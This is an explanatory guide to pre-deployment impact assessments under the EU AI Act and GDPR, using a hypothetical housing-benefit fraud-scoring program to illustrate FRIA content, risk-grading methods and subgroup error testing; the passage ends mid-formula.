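# Impact assessments for AI before deployment, and how Europe could organise the testing and certification of AI products

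## What is an impact assessment for AI, and which checks does European law require before use?

An impact assessment for AI is a documented study in which an organisation works out, before using an AI system, whom the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them and which measures will guard against that harm. Two European Union (EU) laws provide for such studies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required one for risky uses of personal data since 2018. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, will require a second kind from some organisations starting in December 2027. The AI Act also obliges the makers of certain systems to show that the product itself meets a set of requirements, and puts separate duties on companies that build large general models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

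An example helps to keep these duties apart. Suppose a city pays housing benefit to tenants on low incomes, and its staff have time to check about one application in twenty by hand. The city buys a program that scores every application for probable error or fraud and passes those with the highest scores to a caseworker, who alone can refuse them. But a tenant whose application is picked waits longer for the money, has to find payslips and bank statements, and may fall behind with the rent. If the program picks badly, for example by treating a seasonal worker's irregular income as a sign of fraud, the same kind of tenant goes through this every year.

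The AI Act calls the software company the *provider*, the party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The city is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the tenants are *affected persons*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the wording of Article 3 in a marked-up copy of the Act. Under that wording, the provider is the party whose name the system carries, regardless of who wrote the code. A city that commissions the program from a contractor and runs it under the city's own name is therefore both provider and deployer, and has both sets of duties.

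The same article defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that has learned its scoring from past cases meets this definition. Picking one file in twenty at random involves no inference, so it would fall outside the Act, even though it would also give caseworkers files to work on.

### Which systems count as high-risk

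Most duties under the Act depend on what people use a system for. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The second level covers high-risk systems, which are lawful but carry the heaviest duties. The third level carries only transparency duties. For instance, chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The Act leaves nearly all other systems unregulated.

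A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers products under Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws on things like medical devices, toys and lifts. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this category in July 2026. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone, and AI in machinery moves to the EU's separate machinery law.

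The second route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The city's program falls under point 5(a), which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explicitly include housing benefits and list being singled out for further inspection among the harms. According to *Recital 58*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the legislators included these systems because people who apply for such benefits typically depend on them and are in a weak position relative to the authority that grants them.

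Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work. A software company might claim this exemption on the grounds that its program decides nothing and only sorts files for a human being. *Essential Services*, a Commission help page from the AI Act Service Desk, gives an almost identical example from the Commission's draft, a tool that checks benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some for investigation. The Commission treats this tool as high-risk even though a caseworker takes over afterwards, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. The exemption also never applies to systems that profile people, and a score predicting whether a particular tenant has cheated is hard to describe as anything but profiling.

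Not all tools in the same housing office would be high-risk. Software that translates applications from a foreign language falls under point 5(a) but qualifies for the exemption, and software that only works out which department should handle a file falls outside the point. A chatbot that gives a caseworker legal answers about a particular applicant's eligibility is high-risk. Point 5(b), on credit scoring, excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, but point 5(a) has no such exception. A system that flags fraud in mortgage applications can therefore fall outside the high-risk category, while one that flags fraud in housing-benefit applications does not. The guidelines are a draft, and courts may read the Act differently, but the draft leaves little doubt about the city's program.

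### Four checks on one program

Four checks can bear on the program, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Check | Who does it | When | Question it answers | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA), GDPR Article 35 | The organisation that decides why and how to process personal data: here, the city | Before the processing starts | What risks does this use of personal data create for people, and is it necessary and proportionate? | Since May 2018 |
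| Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), AI Act Article 27 | Public bodies and certain private deployers: here, the city | Before first use | Whose fundamental rights could the system harm, in the way this deployer will use it? | From 2 December 2027 |
| Conformity assessment, AI Act Article 43 | The provider, for some systems with an outside body | Before the system goes on sale or into service | Does the product meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems? | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
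| Evaluation of a general-purpose AI model, AI Act Articles 55 and 92 | Providers of the most capable models; the Commission's AI Office may run its own | Before release and again over the model's life | Could the model cause large-scale harm, whatever product it ends up in? | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

The conformity assessment covers the program as a product, while the FRIA covers its use in a particular city, where a program that honestly passed the first check can still do harm. If the company sells the program to fifty cities, it needs only one conformity assessment, which in a case like this it can carry out itself. Each city must then do its own FRIA, because the company cannot know how many seasonal workers live there, how long the city's manual checks take, or whether a flagged tenant keeps receiving money while waiting.

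The DPIA and the FRIA overlap more, because the same city does both at about the same time and both concern people's rights. Risky processing of personal data requires a DPIA, whether or not AI is involved, whereas the FRIA requirement depends on the category of the system and the kind of deployer. Within the covered categories, it applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of systems that score credit or price life and health insurance. A private employer that sorts job applications with high-risk software does not have to do a FRIA, though it will usually have to do a DPIA.

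Cities that must do both a DPIA and a FRIA can reuse material. The amended Article 27, printed in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets a deployer refer in its FRIA to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them in. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, goes further and combines the two in a single 64-page form. It keeps separate steps for deciding whether each assessment is necessary, which seems right because the two are required in different circumstances. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on the market, of the FRIA's results, whereas the results of an ordinary DPIA do not go to an authority.

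Evaluation of general-purpose models matters to the city only if its program contains one, such as a large language model that reads tenants' letters. The model's provider will have tested it for much larger dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, without knowing anything about housing benefit. Enforcement of the AI Act has also got furthest for general-purpose models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers.

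### Where the idea comes from

Impact assessments were first used for projects such as dams and motorways. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before going ahead with major projects, and the European Community adopted a similar directive in 1985. The basic approach has hardly changed, in that the body that wants a project still studies its possible harms in writing before committing to it. Privacy regulators adopted the method for databases in the 1990s, and the GDPR made it a legal duty across the EU under the name data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

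The FRIA also comes from human rights work. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advice note for EU-funded researchers, Mantelero (2026) traces it back to the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, companies should look for the harm their business does to people's rights, in whatever area it arises. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act in 2021 did not include a FRIA, but the European Parliament pressed for one during the negotiations.

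Conformity assessment comes from a different tradition, the product-safety law behind the CE mark on toys and lifts. A manufacturer that shows its lift meets the requirements can sell it anywhere in the EU, without a new assessment in each building of how the lift will affect the people who live there. The AI Act combines both traditions, so the company and the city each have something to assess.

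### When the rules start to apply

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus delayed the stage that concerns the city. Rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and those for Annex I systems apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. The Official Journal, the authoritative source, dates the amending regulation 8 July 2026. The regulation appeared there on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Other published accounts differ on when it passed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026, but EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval only on 29 June.

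Recitals 2 and 40 of the European Union regulation give the legislators' reasons for the delay. The technical standards setting out how providers can comply were late, as was the Commission's guidance, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the system needs. The legislators judged that applying the rules on the old date would have raised compliance costs by more than the earlier start was worth. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, the rules will apply without them unless Parliament and the Council amend the Act again.

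The amendment also postpones the FRIA, because it delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 27 is in Section 3. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* confirms the new date of 2 December 2027. Compliance guides may still give August 2026. For example, Compliance Kit's *High-Risk AI under Annex III*, a workbook written during the negotiations, gives 2 August 2026 as the FRIA date and describes it as unchanged. The legislators did not postpone Section 5, which contains Article 43 on conformity assessment. This makes little practical difference, because a conformity assessment measures a system against the requirements in Section 2, which are postponed.

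The official reasons apply less well to the FRIA than to the product rules. A city can ask which tenants its program could hurt without a technical standard on data quality. It does need an authority to notify, and it is entitled to a questionnaire template. The AI Office published the template only as a draft, on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. A city can still do the study early without an authority or a final template, and the AI Office has asked for volunteers to try the draft on one of their own systems.

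### Systems already in use

Under Article 111(2) of the amended Act, high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the rules apply are covered only if their design changes significantly after the rules' start date. The amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, a deadline the amendment did not change.

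If the company first sells its program in March 2027 and never alters the design, the company and the city have until 2 August 2030 to meet the Act's requirements, including the FRIA. If the company redesigns the program in 2028, the requirements apply from then. If the program first reaches the market in January 2028, there is no grace period, so the conformity assessment and the FRIA must both come before the first tenant gets a score.

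Under Recital 39 of the European Union regulation, the grace period depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. A second city that buys the same unaltered program in 2029 therefore gets the same grace period as the first, even though the program is new to its tenants. Private deployers have no final deadline, so a bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in 2027 could run it unaltered for decades without having to carry out a FRIA.

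Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Older systems have had no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging whether a change was foreseen. A change of purpose is easier to recognise. If the company adapted the program to score applications for disability benefit as well, most people would call the change significant. It is much harder to say whether retraining the same program on newer housing files would count. The rule also gives providers a reason to get products onto the market before December 2027 and then avoid changing the design, even if a redesign would make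 the program fairer to tenants.

The grace period covers only the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The Act's bans and the GDPR apply to old and new systems alike. A city can lawfully start using its program in the spring of 2027 without a FRIA, but it needs a DPIA before the program processes the first real application.

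## What should an impact assessment cover?

Article 27(1) of the AI Act, printed in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, lists six items that a FRIA must contain. None of them includes a scale for grading risks or defines a result that would require the deployer to give up the plan. A city that wants either has to use a method from outside the Act.

### The six items of Article 27(1)

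Under item (a), the deployer describes its process for using the system, in line with the provider's intended purpose. For the housing-benefit program, this means describing the whole path of an application, including when the program scores it, whether the caseworker sees reasons or only a number, and what happens to the tenant's money in the meantime. Much of the possible harm comes from what happens to the money, which the software company doesn't control.

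Item (b) covers the period and frequency of use. Frequency matters because a program that rescores every running claim each month can select a tenant with an unusual income pattern for a check up to twelve times a year, while one that scores each application only on arrival can do so once.

Item (c) is the list of people and groups whom the system is likely to affect in this particular setting. "Tenants" would be too coarse. A useful list for this city would have seasonal workers and the self-employed on it, and the children of both, who live on the same benefit. (How to find such groups, test the system on each and consult them is a subject of its own.)

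The core of the assessment is item (d), the specific risks of harm to each of those groups, taking into account what the provider has disclosed in the system's instructions. An entry such as "a seasonal worker with a correct application waits six weeks longer for the money" is specific enough for somebody to check, unlike "risk of bias".

Under item (e), the deployer describes how it will carry out human oversight according to the provider's instructions for use. In the example, only a caseworker can refuse an application, but readers learn little from that unless they also know how many flagged files each caseworker handles a day and whether caseworkers can drop a flag without writing a justification. The item refers only to the instructions, so if they lack detail, the description can too.

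Item (f) covers the measures the deployer will take "in the case of the materialisation of those risks", including internal governance and complaints. Read literally, it concerns what happens after the harm, so a city could satisfy it with a named manager and a complaints address without making any harm less likely. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's copy of the article, also reproduces Recital 96, which treats oversight and complaint handling as ways of mitigating risk. But a recital helps to interpret the law and creates no duty of its own.

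The duty applies to the first use of a system. Under Article 27(2), a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA "in similar cases", or on an assessment the provider already has, and must update the information when it considers that one of the six items has changed. The deployer itself decides whether cases are similar and whether an item has changed, so a second city that buys the same program could copy the first city's FRIA even if far more of its tenants do seasonal work.

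### Which deployers must do one

Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for nearly all Annex III systems. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Other deployers must carry out a FRIA only for credit scoring and for life and health insurance.

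Article 27 leaves out critical infrastructure, so a public water company need not do a FRIA for the AI that controls its network. It also leaves out systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product under Annex I. A public hospital therefore need not do a FRIA for a diagnostic system that is high-risk purely as a medical device, but must do one for software that ranks emergency patients, which Annex III lists. Car insurers are also exempt. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

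### What Parliament wanted in 2023

The European Parliament had asked for much more. Its negotiating position of 14 June 2023 would have required an assessment from every deployer of an Annex III system, including private employers, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. Deployers would have had to verify that the planned use complied with fundamental rights law, assess harm to marginalised groups and the environment, and write a detailed plan for mitigating any harm they found. A deployer that could not produce such a plan would have had to refrain from using the system.

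Parliament also wanted to require deployers other than small and medium-sized firms to notify the supervisory authority, involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible, and give bodies such as equality and consumer agencies six weeks to respond. Public authorities would have had to publish a summary of the assessment. In the final text, consultation appears only in Recital 96, under which deployers "could" involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate.

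Some academic papers still describe the earlier version. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) lists the six-week window and the publication duty among the Act's requirements, but Article 27 contains neither. Annex VIII does require public authorities to enter a summary of their findings when they register a system in the EU database. The most serious loss is probably the duty to refrain. Under the final Article 27, a city can record a grave risk, report it and go ahead, unless another law stops it.

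### Reusing the DPIA, and the draft template

Before July 2026, Article 27(4) of the AI Act said that where a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) already met one of the obligations of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the FRIA "shall complement" it. It was unclear whether the FRIA had to repeat the DPIA's material or could leave it out. The EU's amending regulation settled this by allowing the FRIA to cross-refer to the DPIA or copy passages from it. Readers may need to check which wording they have, because Mishcon de Reya's copy has the old paragraph and artificialintelligenceact.eu prints the new and old wording one after the other.

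The city can reuse its DPIA only where the two assessments overlap. The DPIA will already describe how the city processes applicants' data, why it needs the data and what risks this creates for the applicants, which covers much of item (a) and part of item (d). It may well not cover the caseworkers' oversight of the scores. Copying passages into the FRIA is more practical than referring to them, because the market surveillance authority does not normally receive the DPIA.

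The AI Office's questionnaire template, which Article 27(5) requires, is still a draft. According to the European Commission, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft, which follows the order of Article 27(1). An accompanying notice explains who must do a FRIA and when. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans to turn it into an online tool. The call for volunteers to test the draft closed on 4 December 2026.

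*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out building blocks for a template more than two years before the official draft appeared. A template that follows Article 27(1) closely will make FRIAs comparable, but a city will still need another way to decide which of the risks it has listed is the worst.

### How to grade a risk to a right

Most methods for assessing impact start from the same few questions. In November 2024 a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessor grades each harm by its *scale* (how serious it is for the person harmed), *scope* (how many people it affects), *reversibility* (whether those people can be restored to their earlier situation) and *probability*. Before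 this grading, the assessor studies the context of use and consults the people concerned. Afterwards, the assessor draws up a plan of measures and remedies and revises it over the system's life.

The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, breaks the grading into smaller steps, using tables in the DPD en xarxa template. The team first rates the probability of a harm and the exposure (how much of the group concerned would suffer it), which together give a *likelihood*. It then rates the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it, which together give a *severity*. Likelihood and severity are combined into the overall risk to that right. The team repeats this for each right and uses further tables for the measures it takes to manage the risks. Rijo (2026) reported in October, in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, that the authority now also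 offers free desktop software that rates the four indicators for each affected right.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment works quite differently. It is a questionnaire of around a hundred questions that federal departments must complete for automated decision systems. Answers about matters such as the algorithm, the type of decision and the data earn points, which add up to a raw impact score. Answers about consultation and safeguards add up to a separate mitigation score. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score, and otherwise the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines one of four levels:

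| Level | Score | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual |

The level then determines the safeguards. At levels III and IV, for example, a person must make the final decision. A small difference in mitigation points can change whether this rule applies. A system with a raw score of 58% is at level III. If its department earns 80% of the mitigation points, the score falls to 0.85 × 58 = 49.3%, which is level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. With 79% of the points, the system stays at level III.

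The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives guidance on organising and documenting such an assessment and leaves the scale to the organisation. It recommends deciding in advance who does the assessment, who approves it, when to repeat it, and which uses are sensitive enough to need closer review. The documentation should cover the system, its data and models, the setting where people will use it, the parties it affects, and its benefits and harms. It should also cover failures and foreseeable misuse. Article 27(1) ties the description to the intended purpose, so a FRIA limited to the six items might omit what happens if the city's debt-collection office starts asking for tenants' fraud scores.

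### The housing-benefit program, step by step

Suppose the city receives 10,000 applications a year, 1,000 of them from seasonal workers, and can check 500. Until now it has picked those 500 at random, and about 6% of them were wrong, through fraud or honest mistakes. Before buying the program, the city runs it on last year's files. Caseworkers then check by hand the 500 applications it would have picked, without changing anyone's payments. After seeing the results, the city asks the company for a version that scores a tenant's income over the whole year instead of month by month, and tries that too.

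| | Random picks | Program as delivered | Reworked program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications checked | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong applications found | 30 | 190 | 160 |
| Checks on correct applications | 470 | 310 | 340 |
| Share of seasonal workers checked | 5% | 20% | 7% |
| Share of other applicants checked | 5% | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The program as delivered finds six times as many wrong applications as random selection does, and it leads to checks on fewer tenants who have done nothing wrong. But a seasonal worker is now six times as likely to face a check as anyone else, and each check delays the benefit by about six weeks. An assessment that covered only the totals would leave out this burden on seasonal workers and strongly recommend the program.

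The city next lists the rights at stake. Mantelero, in the advice note for EU-funded researchers, shows that one system can affect several rights. A companion robot in a classroom, for example, may affect the right to education, the rights of the child and freedom of thought. The city identifies three. Late payment affects the right to housing assistance. The uneven checks may affect the right to non-discrimination, since many of the seasonal workers are foreign nationals. Tenants who receive a standard letter that gives no reason for the check cannot contest it properly, which affects the right to an effective remedy. For data protection, the city refers to its DPIA.

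It then rates each right on the four Catalan indicators, from 1 (low) to 4 (very high). Exposure is 1 if the harm reaches less than a tenth of the group concerned, 2 from a tenth to a half, 3 up to nine-tenths, and 4 beyond that. The group is seasonal workers for the first two rights and tenants being checked for the third. Suppose the city combines two ratings by taking their midpoint and rounding up, instead of using the Catalan tables.

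| Right | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort to reverse | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As delivered** | | | | | | | |
| Housing assistance | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 (high) |
| Non-discrimination | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 (very high) |
| Effective remedy | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 (high) |
| **After changes** | | | | | | | |
| Housing assistance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 (medium) |
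| Non-discrimination | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 (medium) |
| Effective remedy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 (medium) |

In the program as delivered, the risk to housing assistance is high. Late payment is certain for some people (4) and affects a fifth of seasonal workers (2), so the likelihood is 3. Six weeks without the money is serious for a low-income household (3), and an eviction over unpaid rent is hard to undo (3), so the severity is also 3. The risk to non-discrimination is higher because the program treats every seasonal worker with more suspicion, including the four in five who are not checked that year.

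The lower half of the table shows the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the city makes three changes: it adopts the reworked program, keeps paying the benefit during a check, and sends each tenant the reason for the check with the name of a caseworker who must answer within ten days. Late payment would now happen only by mistake, so its probability falls to 1, but its severity remains 3 because a family whose money did stop would be no better off than before. The reworked program still picks seasonal workers somewhat more often, but a check now means an afternoon of paperwork for them and no longer stops the money they need for rent.

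Suppose the city council decided before the trial that it would accept a system only if no right was rated above medium, ask for changes if one was high, and refuse the system if one stayed very high. The program fails as delivered and passes once changed, but the changed version misses 30 wrong applications a year that the original would have caught. Tenants who turn out not to qualify will also have to pay back the money they received, so the city needs a repayment plan that does not put them in arrears.

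The payment rule affects this outcome more than the software does. If national law forced the city to suspend payments during a check, even the reworked program would score 3 for both housing assistance and non-discrimination, and the council would have to refuse it or look for other changes. The company could not have discovered this by testing its product.

### Can a score stand for a right?

Many lawyers object to this way of working. They would argue that a right limits what an authority may do to a person in pursuit of a general benefit, and that expressing it as a number that can go up and down makes it look like one more thing to weigh against that benefit. Under Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. Catching 160 more wrong applications or better protecting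 another right does not make an unlawful restriction lawful.

The objection is clearly correct about adding up or averaging different rights. The three risks in the program as delivered average 3.3. If the city also listed freedom of expression and freedom of religion, which the program hardly touches, at 1 each, the average would drop to 2.4, although nothing would have changed for any tenant. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the method for EU-funded AI researchers uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. The council's rule in the example also avoids averaging, since one very high risk is enough to stop the program however the other risks are rated.

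Canada's questionnaire adds all the answers into one total, so a grave effect on a small group can be outweighed by many harmless answers. The total is used to set the level of safeguards, and a department must obey human rights law whatever the score. The questionnaire is therefore defensible as a sorting tool, but an agency would be wrong to treat a low score as proof that its system respects people's rights.

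Grading each right separately does not remove the difficulty. The midpoint rule treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, without good reason. The result also depends on which group is counted. The table measures exposure to discrimination among seasonal workers, all of whom the program treats with suspicion. These workers are only a tenth of the 10,000 applicants, so measuring among all applicants lowers exposure from 4 to 2 and the overall risk from very high to high. The council would then require changes to the program instead of refusing it. Readers of any such assessment should first check which group the percentages refer to.

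Ferrigno and colleagues propose an assessment without scores. The assessor describes the situations in which people will use the system, from general to specific, and identifies which legal obligations apply in each and which rights the system promotes or undermines. Where rights conflict, the assessor uses a proportionality analysis to decide which has priority, and that priority holds only until a more specific fact overrides it (they call this *defeasible reasoning*). In the city's case, protecting public money might justify selecting some applications for a check, but if a check stops a poor household's income for six weeks, the priority may well reverse.

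This is closer to how a court would reason, and it forces the city to give reasons instead of numbers. It also requires legal skill that a small housing office may not have, and two competent lawyers could reach different priorities from the same facts. The formal model and algorithms that might make it easier to apply are still "future work" in the chapter. Most deployers would probably do best to use both methods, with levels for each right to show which harms need attention first, and a written argument about necessity and proportionality wherever a level is high.

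### Effects that a single assessment misses

Another objection to assessing one system at a time is that it can miss the combined effect of several. The reworked program might be one of three that check the city's seasonal workers. The others look for errors in childcare benefit and in local tax relief, and each also picks 7% of seasonal workers a year. If the three programs picked workers independently, a worker's chance of being checked at least once in a year would be 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. The city rejected the original program because of that same figure, yet each of the three could pass its own FRIA.

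In practice the picks would not be independent, because all three programs would use similar income records. Each would tend to pick the same families, so fewer people would face any check but some would face three. Other effects do not appear in anyone's file. If people hear that applying for housing benefit leads to a fraud inquiry, some who are entitled to it will stop applying, and the program will have no applications from them to score.

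Widening the scope of the assessment is part of the answer. Article 27(1)(a) covers the deployer's processes, so a city can describe every automated check that a household may face, and it could assess them together once a year. HUDERIA helps with wider effects because it also covers democracy and the rule of law. The general scenarios of Ferrigno and colleagues could also be used for a whole family of systems, with a shorter assessment for each system.

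None of this covers effects across organisations. The city does not know that a bank's credit-scoring system has turned down the same seasonal workers, and the bank does not know about the city's checks. Only a body that sees many assessments could notice the pattern, and it would need FRIAs that describe affected groups in comparable terms. The objection is therefore sound, but it calls for some further study above the level of the single deployer. The city still needs its own FRIA, because nobody will otherwise work out how six weeks without housing benefit affects a tenant.

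### What a good assessment adds to the legal minimum

A deployer can go beyond the six items in Article 27, and the most useful addition is a comparison with the alternatives. A DPIA must already consider whether the data processing is necessary, and the DPD en xarxa form asks whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results. Article 27(1) has no such item. For the city, the obvious alternative is to keep picking files at random. This treats every group alike, but as long as a check suspends payment, it too delays the benefit of 500 households a year, 470 of which have made no mistake. On the city's scale, that is a high risk to housing assistance. The assessment therefore gives the city a reason to change its payment rule even if it never buys the program. A clearer application form might also be worth trying if many of the wrong applications are honest mistakes.

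A good assessment also states in advance, in numbers, which results would stop the program, because people may later have an interest in explaining bad results away. The city might commit to suspending the program if seasonal workers are checked at more than twice the rate of other applicants in any quarter, or if more than five households lose their payments by mistake. It should name an official who can order the suspension without asking the department that bought the software. The city also needs data from checks that the program did not choose. If it reserves 50 of its 500 checks for applications picked at random, it can keep estimating how many wrong applications the program misses. Otherwise it will learn only about the kinds of tenant the program already flags.

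Item (f) covers redress least fully, since a complaints procedure helps only those who complain. Under Recital 93, deployers should tell people that a high-risk system is in use and that they have a right to an explanation. Tenants who turn out to be right also need a remedy. The assessment could commit the city to pay any missing benefit within days, cover late fees caused by the delay, and delete the mistaken flag so that it does not raise the tenant's score the following year. If the city finds a fault in the program, it should check its records and compensate everyone affected, including tenants who never knew that a program had flagged them.

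## How can an assessment find harm to the most vulnerable people?

In the housing-benefit example, the city found the burden on seasonal workers only because somebody had counted them separately. An assessor therefore has to decide which groups to count separately before seeing any results, starting with those that discrimination law protects but also considering others.

### What makes a person vulnerable

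People are *vulnerable* to an AI system if its mistakes would hurt them more than most people, or if they have less power than most to avoid or correct those mistakes. They can be vulnerable because they belong to a group, such as children or minorities whom officials already treat with suspicion, or because of their situation, which can change. A tenant with savings can wait six weeks for housing benefit, but a year later, after losing a job, the same tenant may face eviction over such a delay. Dependence, poverty, age, disability and insecure migration status often occur together, and one can make another worse. For example, someone who fears losing their residence permit may not dare to complain about a late payment.

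The AI Act does not define vulnerability. Article 7(2), in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, comes closest, listing what the Commission must consider before adding a use to the high-risk list. One criterion is whether people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out. Another is whether they are in a weak position towards the deployer because of status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age. Both criteria concern a relationship, so a tenant can be vulnerable in dealing with the housing office but not with a company that recommends films.

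Three other provisions give vulnerable people some protection, but none would help the city's tenants much. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. An app that detects money trouble and steers people towards ruinous loans might break this rule. The city's program probably wouldn't, because it delays payments without manipulating anyone.

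Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether a high-risk system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. This should lead the software company to consider tenants' children. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reduce through design or technical information, which leaves out the city's rule on suspending payments. Under Article 16(l), high-risk systems must also meet the EU's accessibility rules for disabled users. Meeting those rules should allow a blind caseworker to operate the program, but it does not show whether the program's scores are fair to blind tenants.

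### Counting by group

A basic subgroup test compares two kinds of error. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of people with correct applications whom the program flags anyway. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong applications that it fails to flag. Suppose 6% of applications are wrong among seasonal workers and other applicants alike, and the program as delivered makes these errors:

| | Seasonal workers | Other applicants | All |
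|---|---|---|---|
| Correct applications | 940 | 8,460 | 9,400 |
| Of these, flagged | 150 | 160 | 310 |
| **False-alarm rate** | 16.0% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| Wrong applications | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Of these, not flagged | 10 | 400 | 410 |
| **Miss rate** | 17% | 74% | 68% |

The overall false-alarm rate is low, at 3.3%, and close to the rate for other applicants because they make up nine-tenths of the total. It obscures a large difference between the groups, since a seasonal worker with a correct application is more than eight times as likely to come under suspicion as another applicant with a correct one. The miss rates also reflect this closer scrutiny of seasonal workers, as the program catches most of their mistakes and misses most of other applicants'. In systems that give help, such as software that ranks emergency patients, a miss can be more serious than a false alarm.

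The miss rates are less certain because the city estimated the number of wrong applications from 500 random checks, only about 50 of which would have involved seasonal workers. About three of those 50 applications would have been wrong, which is too few to estimate the error rate for seasonal workers reliably. The city would need more random checks on seasonal workers before relying on the second half of the table.

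The city can start by comparing groups defined by the grounds in discrimination law, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. It can then add people whose lives the program's data describe badly, who may include those with irregular incomes, several recent addresses or relatives sharing a flat. It should also look at *intersections*, meaning people who belong to two or more groups. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 15% for migrant women and non-migrant men, and 5% for migrant men and non-migrant women, with equal numbers in each group. The average would be 10% for women, men, migrants and non-migrants alike. Separate tests by sex and by migration status would show no difference, although migrant women face three times the rate of migrant men.

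The provider should supply some of these figures, because Article 13(3)(b) requires the instructions for use to state the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". A city that wants to be sure of getting them should require them in the purchase contract.

### How many people a test needs

Small groups produce unreliable percentages. Suppose the city tests the reworked program on single parents who do seasonal work, and finds six false alarms among 60 people with correct applications. That is 10%, but six could easily have been three or eleven by chance. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. One good method for small groups is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n the number of people and z = 1.96, its limits are:

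(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

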